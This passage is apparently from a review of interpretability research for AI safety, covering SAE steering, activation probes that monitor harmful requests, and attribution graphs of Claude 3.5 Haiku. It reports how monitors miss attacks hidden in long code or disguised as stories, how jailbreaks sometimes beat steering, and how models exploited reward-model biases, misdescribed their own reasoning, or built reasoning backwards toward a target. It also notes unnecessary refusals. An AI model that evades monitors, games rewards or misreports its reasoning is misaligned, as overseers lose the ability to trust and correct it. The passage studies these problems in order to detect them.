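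To find useful features, Arad and colleagues strengthen each one during a single pass through a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They list the 20 words that the feature's direction most directly promotes and look at the one the model now ranks highest. The output score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the word's rank among the model's predictions, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p$ is the word's probability. A feature that raises the probability from almost zero to 0.8 and puts the word at the top scores about 0.8. Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B using only features that scored at least 0.1.

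| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Contrast directions | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before they applied the filter. They suggest this may be due to a different sample of instructions or variation in the judge. The filter itself improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also removed the concepts whose features were hard to steer with, whereas the other methods were scored on all the concepts. Researchers can therefore identify good steering features with little compute, but the filter does not help with a concept whose only known feature fails it.

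*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. It recommends also considering features with similar directions, in case the dictionary has split the concept across several features.

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each tag, they looked for features that fired often on posts with the tag and rarely on others. They then applied a lenient version of the output-score filter and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original test.

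The new labels and selection appear to matter more than the output-score filter, because removing the filter reduced performance only modestly. Random features with their old labels still scored about as poorly as in the original test. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, which they present as a change from AxBench. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, so this choice probably explains little of the improvement.

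The comparison with LoRA also favours the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on those concepts too, probably because they were simpler, and LoRA might have done so as well. The claim in their subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines is true of the contrast directions in the original test but not of prompting. The features came close to prompting at getting the concept into the answer, so the remaining gap must come mainly from worse fluency and instruction-following, the same kind of side effect that O'Brien and colleagues found.

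### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

For Phi-3 Mini, the system prompt was the better choice if general ability mattered most, because it barely affected accuracy. Steering was better at resisting the disguised requests in Wild Guard. Both caused unnecessary refusals, and the system prompt caused more of them on XSTest. Users can try to persuade the model to ignore an instruction, but they cannot unclamp a feature that way. Even so, the Crescendo and PAIR attacks sometimes succeeded against the steered model.

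O'Brien and colleagues did not compare steering with additional fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning could have achieved the same refusal rate with less damage. Even after extensive safety training, Phi-3 Mini failed to refuse about 42% of the unsafe Wild Guard prompts. Fine-tuning needs suitable examples and changes the weights, whereas a developer can switch steering on for a single conversation. Fine-tuning may need only a few examples, though, as it did to reverse emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

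Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can test whether a feature's label matches its effect.

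## Detecting harmful requests: learned features against linear probes

Unlike steering, a monitor reads a model's activations without changing them, so it leaves the model's abilities intact. A company can run a monitor on every conversation and block or re-examine the suspicious ones. The monitor only needs a number that is high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. That number could be the strength of an SAE feature for harmful intent or the output of a linear probe.

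In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with a linear probe for detecting harmful requests. The probe performed clearly better, and the team gave SAE research lower priority, although it had released the Gemma Scope SAEs.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

There is no correct answer to check an SAE's learned features against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something simpler. They expected features to do best on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. They hoped that a detector restricted to a few features would have to rely on the relevant concepts.

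The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and took activations from layer 20. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak would have stopped the model from refusing. The 4,046 training prompts mixed requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful instructions, with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. They also made some prompts that looked dangerous but were harmless, for example by asking only how many words a harmful text contained.

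Another 1,014 prompts of the same kinds formed the validation set. A final set of 3,850 prompts came from other collections and contained jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that did not appear in training, such as a request to repeat a text in capitals.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe's AUROC was 1.0 on both the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt.

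The best single feature did much worse than a linear probe and could not properly separate even the training prompts. Combining features largely closed the gap on familiar prompts, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set. But these combinations did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to have an advantage.

One possible reason was that the dictionaries had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. The researchers trained them further on real chat data. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and the best single feature came close to the probe in some cases. Training new dictionaries entirely on chat data worked no better.

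### What the dictionary lost

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes can use all the information the dictionary preserves, not just a few features. The table shows the drop in AUROC compared with a probe on the original activations.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kinds | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
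| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts but not on new ones. With the original dictionary, the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, compared with about 0.1% for the probe on the original activations. The reconstruction error apparently contained some of the information that made the linear probe reliable.

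This is probably not the whole explanation. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many features to express it. The dictionary may also represent accidental differences between datasets just as well as it represents the relevant concepts, so restricting a detector to a few features would not favour the right ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of such causes but could not separate them.

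The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for telling the harmful and harmless training sets apart responded to question marks. The researchers then realised that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. These corrections also helped the linear probe, so the SAE contributed to the probe's near-perfect score.

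### Kantamneni and colleagues: 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit linear probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), published a month earlier, made a much broader comparison using 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the main results also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

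To build an SAE probe, they first ranked the features by how much their average strength on the last token differed between the two classes:

$$s_i = \left|\,\bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{yes}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{no}}\,\right|$$

The researchers kept the top 16 or 128 features and trained a linear classifier on how strongly each one was active. They compared it with five standard methods that used the model's activations instead of the features: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

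The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to these five methods would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. Reporting the best of many SAE probes on the test data would have favoured SAEs, because some would do well by luck.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because an SAE discards some information. They thought SAE features would be more useful when the training data made it hard to learn a good probe, so they created four such conditions.

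| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% of examples in the "yes" class | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No average gain |
| Changed distribution | Test texts altered in eight datasets, for example by translation | Logistic regression generally better |

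In the last two conditions, the validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

An SAE probe can fail when the distribution changes. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations the AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. But the coffee feature in Llama 3.1 8B fired in three languages, so an English label is not enough to tell whether a feature fires in other languages.

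Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why an earlier Anthropic study of biology-related misuse had found a slight advantage for SAE features. That study used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, instead of its strength on the last token only. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%, but the linear probes still used only the last token. After the researchers added a competing probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

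Across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, newer designs performed slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. The designers had mostly aimed for better reconstruction at a given sparsity, and those gains brought little improvement on these tasks.

The best result for features came from a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text but often did not match the labels. About 25% of the labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than either logistic regression or a probe with 128 features, perhaps because classifiers trained on faulty labels partly learn the errors. However, the researchers later found that logistic regression could also have led them to the mislabelled sentences.

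### Detecting a known concept and discovering an unknown one

Marks, who had led the auditing game with the planted objective, objected that these experiments do not test whether SAE dictionaries are good. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier using a few of them might generalise no better than a linear probe. In Marks's view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they do not, that would count against this use of interpretability in general, not against SAEs in particular.

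Marks prefers tests in which people use their understanding of the features. In one earlier project, a classifier had learned to use gender as a shortcut, and the researchers removed the gender-related features. They did this without examples labelled by gender, which a linear probe would have needed. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

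Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that a small deficit would not have worried him, but that a large one suggested either that the model has no concept of harmful intent or that the SAEs had failed to find it.

The objection is strong against the experiments with a few features, but it does not apply to the probes on reconstructed activations. Those probes could use the entire reconstruction and still did worse on new prompts, so the dictionary had lost useful information. The living-room feature is also a problem with the dictionary and its labels, however well small classifiers work. A company choosing a monitor can pick the detector that works better without knowing why it does.

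A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. A linear probe trained on those labels would match the human definition, while an SAE feature might match the model's concept and so look inaccurate. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. Smith and colleagues labelled prompts by the user's intent, regardless of whether the model refused, so their results cannot settle whether the commenter is right.

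Another reply was that a dictionary is the wrong tool for detection. In the same exchange, which Marks copied to the forum, the researcher Tom McGrath argued that unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new. The feature for internal conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet and the question-mark feature in DeepMind's data support this argument, since nobody was looking for either. However, researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with simpler methods. In the auditing game, semantic search found the crucial documents, just as the SAE had. In one of the 113 datasets, AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones, and researchers could find this from an SAE feature or by checking which tokens in ordinary text most activated a linear probe.

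In explaining DeepMind's decision, Smith and colleagues also cite the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, the poor steering scores in AxBench and a failed attempt to use features to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They planned to keep SAEs as one tool among several, but said that the field had probably invested too much in them.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, turned the decision into a general policy. The team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from a practical safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant for practical use. It still considers SAEs powerful for unsupervised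 discovery, but recommends building a labelled dataset once researchers know what they are looking for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses.

### A catalogue of safety features

Other groups continue to build dictionaries specifically for safety. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. Researchers can use such a catalogue to see which of these features respond to a given prompt.

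How accurately a dictionary reconstructed activations was a poor guide to whether it contained safety-related features. Weng and colleagues trained several dictionaries on the output of one MLP block, varying how many features could be active on each token. The dictionary with 2,000 active features reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the researchers could not identify any of its features as related to safety. The dictionary with 200 active features had a reconstruction error almost 50 times as large, but they identified 1,160 safety-related features in it.

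To test each label, a language model used it to predict where the feature would fire, and the predictions were correlated with the feature's real activity. The best of three labelling models achieved an average correlation of only 0.33. The catalogue also has gaps. Three features that usually responded to the addresses of pornographic websites were barely active for onlyfans.com, although the model confidently classified it as an adult site, so a monitor based on those features would have missed it. Most of the evidence is correlational, with steering tests on only a few features, and the catalogue does not cover deception by the model itself.

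### Why a 99% accurate monitor can be mostly wrong

AUROC does not show how a detector will perform when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags are correct, or about 1 in 100.

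In general, if $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $s$ the share of these that the monitor catches and $q$ the share of harmless requests it flags, the proportion of correct flags is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + q\,(1-p)}$$

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the flags to be correct. Catching the last 1% of harmful requests would barely change the proportion of flags that are correct.

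Small differences in AUROC also matter at this scale. A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 would, on average, rank about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests above a given harmful one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95, roughly what DeepMind's probe scored on rebuilt activations from new kinds of prompt, would rank about 50,000 above it. Both numbers would probably be lower in real traffic, which contains fewer deliberately confusing prompts than DeepMind's test did.

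### Monitors in use in 2026

Developers deal with false alarms by checking exchanges in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange. If its score is high enough, a separate language model examines the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

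In a month-long trial from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were truly harmful, at most a fifth of those refusals would be correct, which is still far better than 1 in 100. Many false alarms from the probe were acceptable because it did not refuse anything by itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

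Combining the probe with a separate classifier also improved accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues found that their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so together they caught more attacks. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the final system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

Google DeepMind has used probes in its chatbot, Gemini, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) shows that the near-perfect linear probe of 2025 is not enough in practice. The paper's simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten consecutive ones score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens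 gives 5 and reveals the attack, but it also makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because any one of their many ten-token stretches could score high.

The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on attacks hidden in code of up to about a million tokens, on equally long harmless prompts, and on attacks that Gemini disguised as stories.

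| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe learns which tokens matter, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It solved the problem of input length but still missed more than 40% of the disguised attacks. This is partly because Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash decide the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain reduced the overall error below that of either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of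 uncertainty were wide.

Neither company's monitor uses SAE features or individual neurons, another possible basis for detectors. Cunningham and colleagues mention classifiers built on SAE features only as related work, including Anthropic's earlier study of biology-related misuse. They say OpenAI's comparable system starts with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology. In the basic SAE design, calculating the strength of one feature takes no more compute than running a linear probe on the same activation, so compute alone would not rule out features. But these companies know which requests they want to catch and can collect or generate thousands of examples, and linear probes have done best under those conditions.

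## Tracing a wrong answer: what features explain about a model's reasoning

A monitor can flag a harmful request without anyone knowing how the model arrives at its reply, but explaining the reply requires knowing which features contributed to it and how they affected one another. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced these features and their interactions in some detail for one kind of wrong answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024.

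They assembled 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Haiku got all of them right. They then put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm. In an invented example, a user announces a plan to ruin a neighbour's car, then asks which of two liquids strips car paint. Haiku now often picked the wrong option, and its accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

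Guessing would score about 50%, while a model that always withheld the right answer would score 0%. The score could therefore mean that the model deliberately withholds the right answer on some questions, or that the harmful statement merely disrupts the process it uses to answer.

### Explanations that failed

The harmful statement might have changed what the model represented as true. To test this, the researchers used a "correct answer" feature that normally fires on the right option. The feature came from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features span several layers. The harmful statement weakened the feature, but in 93% of cases it still fired more strongly on the right option than on the wrong one. If the feature tracks correctness, the model usually had the correct information available.

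The error was already present before the late layers, so it was not caused by a late layer swapping the right option for the wrong one. The evidence comes from attention. An attention block contains several heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives every earlier token a score and copies most from the tokens with the highest scores. In Haiku, some heads find the answer to multiple-choice questions by giving the right option a high score. With the harmful statement present, these heads often attended to the wrong option.

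### How harm and refusal features turned attention away

The remaining explanation was that something interfered with the heads themselves. A head's score for an earlier token depends on the features active on both tokens. Leaving out the reconstruction error, one can write it as

$$s = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, M_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current token and $g_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on the earlier one. The head's weights and the directions of the two features determine $M_{ij}$. If it is positive, the head attends more when both features are present, and if it is negative, the head attends less.

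On an ordinary question, the current token has a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer. This feature interacts positively with the "correct answer" feature on the right option, so the head copies the right letter forward. With the harmful statement, this interaction remains, but a refusal feature also becomes active on the current token and creates a competing interaction, a negative one with harm-detection features on the earlier tokens. Anthropic calls this feature "refuse and redirect" because, on ordinary text, it fires where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

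An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce a wrong answer. Suppose the normal interaction gives the right option a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. A head that attended only to these two options would give the right one 88% of its attention. Now suppose harm detection is stronger on the right option, because that option would help the user do harm, and the new interaction subtracts 2.5 from the right option's score and 0.3 from the wrong one's. The scores become 0.5 and 0.7, and the right option gets only 45% of the attention.

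For comparison, the researchers measured the interactions for 1,000 random pairs of features. The interaction between harm detection and the refusal feature was 3.4 standard deviations below their average, while the one between the "correct answer" and refusal features was negligible. The refusal feature therefore reduces the head's attention to content that the model represents as harmful, whether or not that content is the correct answer.

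The researchers then changed the features and measured the effect on accuracy:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 100% |
| Harmful statement | 48.1% |
| Harmful statement, refusal feature suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful statement, harm detection strengthened on the wrong option | 81% |
| Harmful statement, base model | 100% |

Suppressing one feature removed most of the wrong answers, which gives it a necessity score of about 0.87 on Barez and colleagues' measure. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because it would hardly make the model more accurate. The researchers got the same result when they suppressed the feature only where it affected certain attention heads in the middle layers, so the feature seems to act through attention. However, they used the same 129 questions to find the feature and to test it, and they did not report how suppressing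 it affected ordinary refusals.

This account covers the main path but leaves some of the computation unexplained. If harm detection on the right option drives attention away, weakening it there should restore the right answer, but this did not work consistently. Anthropic suggests that the model may assess harm with many features over several layers, so weakening one changes little. The reconstruction error also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not fully describe.

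There is no evidence that the model aimed to mislead, although the case has much of what a claim of deception requires. The answers were false, the correct information was usually available, and suppressing a feature that was active at the time changed the answers. But the mechanism doesn't require the model to work out what the user will believe. It requires only two influences competing within the same heads, which could plausibly produce the roughly even split between right and wrong answers.

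The same refusal feature also interacts negatively with a feature for lists of medical symptoms, which may partly explain why the model tends to send users to a doctor instead of offering a diagnosis. The researchers saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one.

The base model was unaffected, so the behaviour must have appeared during later training, although that training may have put an existing mechanism to a new use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of Haiku, had already reported something similar. Haiku's features for harmful requests, active mainly in conversations, drew on features for particular kinds of harmful content, active mainly in ordinary text. Fine-tuning had apparently combined concepts that the model already had.

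### How an attribution graph works

The harm-framing study examined attention directly, which Anthropic's main method for tracing features does not do. That method produces attribution graphs, which trace the influence of active features for a single prompt.

MLP blocks make it difficult to trace SAE features from layer to layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so a circuit (the set of components that together produce a behaviour) becomes too large to study. Their solution was the transcoder, whose features replace the whole MLP block.

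Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The estimated output of the MLP block in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features in layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the directions they add in layer $\ell$. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. (The same approach also works with ordinary neurons in place of features.)

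Putting these estimates in place of all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, which approximates the original. To study a particular prompt, the researchers make the approximation exact. They add the reconstruction errors back as fixed quantities and hold the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each token, at the values from the original model. They also fix the factors by which the model rescales its activations. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and tokens:

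$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of source $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to feature $t$, and $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. Feature $t$ becomes active if $h_t$ exceeds its threshold. For example, suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", and a "capital" feature has strength 3 and a connection of weight 0.4 to the same feature. They contribute 2 and 1.2 to its total input. If the threshold is 2.5, the "Austin" feature becomes active only when both contribute.

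Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The researchers prune the graph by keeping the parts that most influence the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. It may still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so they group features that have related meanings and play similar roles. A trained researcher can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two.

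When Haiku was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model also used the intermediate step.

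### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku calculates 36 + 59. To find out what each feature responded to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph showed two paths working in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 led to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and this led to a feature for sums near 92.
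- The other path found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for adding two such numbers, which in turn led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The two results together give 95, because the other numbers ending in 5 are further from 92.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the answer it had given in that conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had described its method wrongly even though its answer was right.

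The false description is not evidence that Haiku was hiding anything. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add through whatever weight changes improved its predictions, and nothing in training required the two to match. An auditor who asks a model why it did something suspicious faces the same problem, because a plausible answer may describe how a person would have done it rather than how the model did.

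The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active in many other contexts, and Lindsey and colleagues tested one of them. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This change is stronger evidence for the label than activity on sums alone, because the text contains no addition problem.

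In the arithmetic example, Haiku gave its explanation only after the answer. A model that writes out its working first can use what it has written, so its written reasoning may be closer to its actual computation, but this is not guaranteed. In another of the study's examples, Haiku had a target answer to reach, and the graph showed it working backwards from the target to invent an intermediate value that would lead there. Someone who read only the written steps would see a calculation that seemed to support the answer, and would miss that Haiku had constructed it to reach the target.

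### Invented papers and chocolate soup

The graphs also suggested a cause for some false statements. In conversations, features for the assistant activate a feature for being unable to answer, so declining seems to be Haiku's default. Features for well-known people and things suppress that feature. Lindsey and colleagues could make the model act as though it knew something it did not by changing the features for knowing or not knowing an answer. They found some evidence that an error made without this intervention had a similar cause. Haiku incorrectly named a paper by a particular researcher, apparently because the familiar name suppressed the default even though the model could not recall a paper. On this account, the mistake came from a poor estimate of the model's own knowledge, not an intention to mislead.

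The study also revisited the version of Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for reward-model biases contributed to this answer, as expected from the auditing game, but only weakly. Features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, had stronger paths directly to the word "chocolate". Training had apparently taught the model both to exploit biases in general and, separately, to mention chocolate in recipes.

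Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so they were necessary on this prompt, but they supplied only a small part of the total influence. A researcher who had tried only that intervention might have wrongly concluded that the hidden objective was the main cause of the answer. The bias features were also active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, so an auditor could not tell from their activity alone which answers they had affected.

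### What the graphs leave out

Every graph contains error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Researchers can measure how much an error node influences later features, but they cannot interpret it or trace where it came from, so any path that begins at one has an unexplained source. Missing features are a related problem. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku plans rhymes and found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. They could not tell whether the model had improvised the other poems or the transcoder had missed the plan.

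Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the harm-framing study, a graph could have shown information about the wrong option reaching the output, but it would have missed the most important step, in which the refusal feature shifted the heads' attention away from the right option. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap when Haiku gave the opposite of "small". The features for opposites influenced the answer by changing where heads attended, which the graph did not capture.

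Each graph also describes a single prompt, because the errors and attention patterns differ from one prompt to the next. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The broad mechanism was similar, but the most important features differed. Comparing graphs can show that a mechanism generalises but may underestimate how far, because a dictionary can use different features for the same concept in different contexts.

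Researchers also decide how to group features and what to call each group. The simplified diagrams in the study depend on these decisions, and another researcher might group the same features differently. To reduce the risk of fitting the groups to the results, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups and labels before measuring the effects of changing the features. This makes the test of a particular diagram more reliable, but it does not show that the diagram is the only reasonable summary.

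A more basic concern is that the replacement model may reach the same output through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues report that, without the corrections for a particular prompt, even the best transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the original's next token only 50% of the time, on a varied set of texts that left out the easiest predictions. The corrections make the outputs match exactly, but the two models may still respond differently to a change.

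*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how a transcoder's route to an answer can differ from the model's. In a small artificial network whose workings the researchers knew, cross-layer transcoders could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations, which gave the right output but left out the intermediate steps. If a model first infers Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, a transcoder feature for Dallas that can write to every later layer could produce both results by itself, and the graph would show only a shortcut. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this because the shortcut may require fewer active features. The study also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

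Experiments on the original model are the best protection against this problem, but some provide stronger evidence than others. In Anthropic's method, an intervention fixes the activations up to a chosen layer, so direct effects within those layers automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successful cases, and even they explain only a small part of what the model computed. According to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring models' features, researchers at several organisations, including Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire, have since replicated and extended the method. Their work makes the method easier to check and use, but it does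 not change the original success rate.

These limits matter most when researchers look for dangerous reasoning and find none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden process, and that a method would detect it a quarter of the time and never raises false alarms. If the method finds nothing, the probability of danger falls only to 7.7%. The detection rate is invented, but Lindsey and colleagues say of their own method that a failure to find problems would be only very modest evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance that the method missed them.

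### Anthropic's change of priorities

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone. They doubted that cross-layer transcoders were the best long-term way to describe a model and expected to publish significantly different methods. By the end of 2026, the team had also changed its main aim, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. It had historically focused on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

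Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, partly because of disappointing results with SAEs. Lindsey's first reasons are that safety work now requires researchers to explain misaligned behaviour that has already happened, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how further training will affect a model.

Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to find problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Haiku's account of its addition was wrong, but the calculation was harmless. These newer models may make an important decision without writing any account of it, which makes methods that examine activations more urgent.

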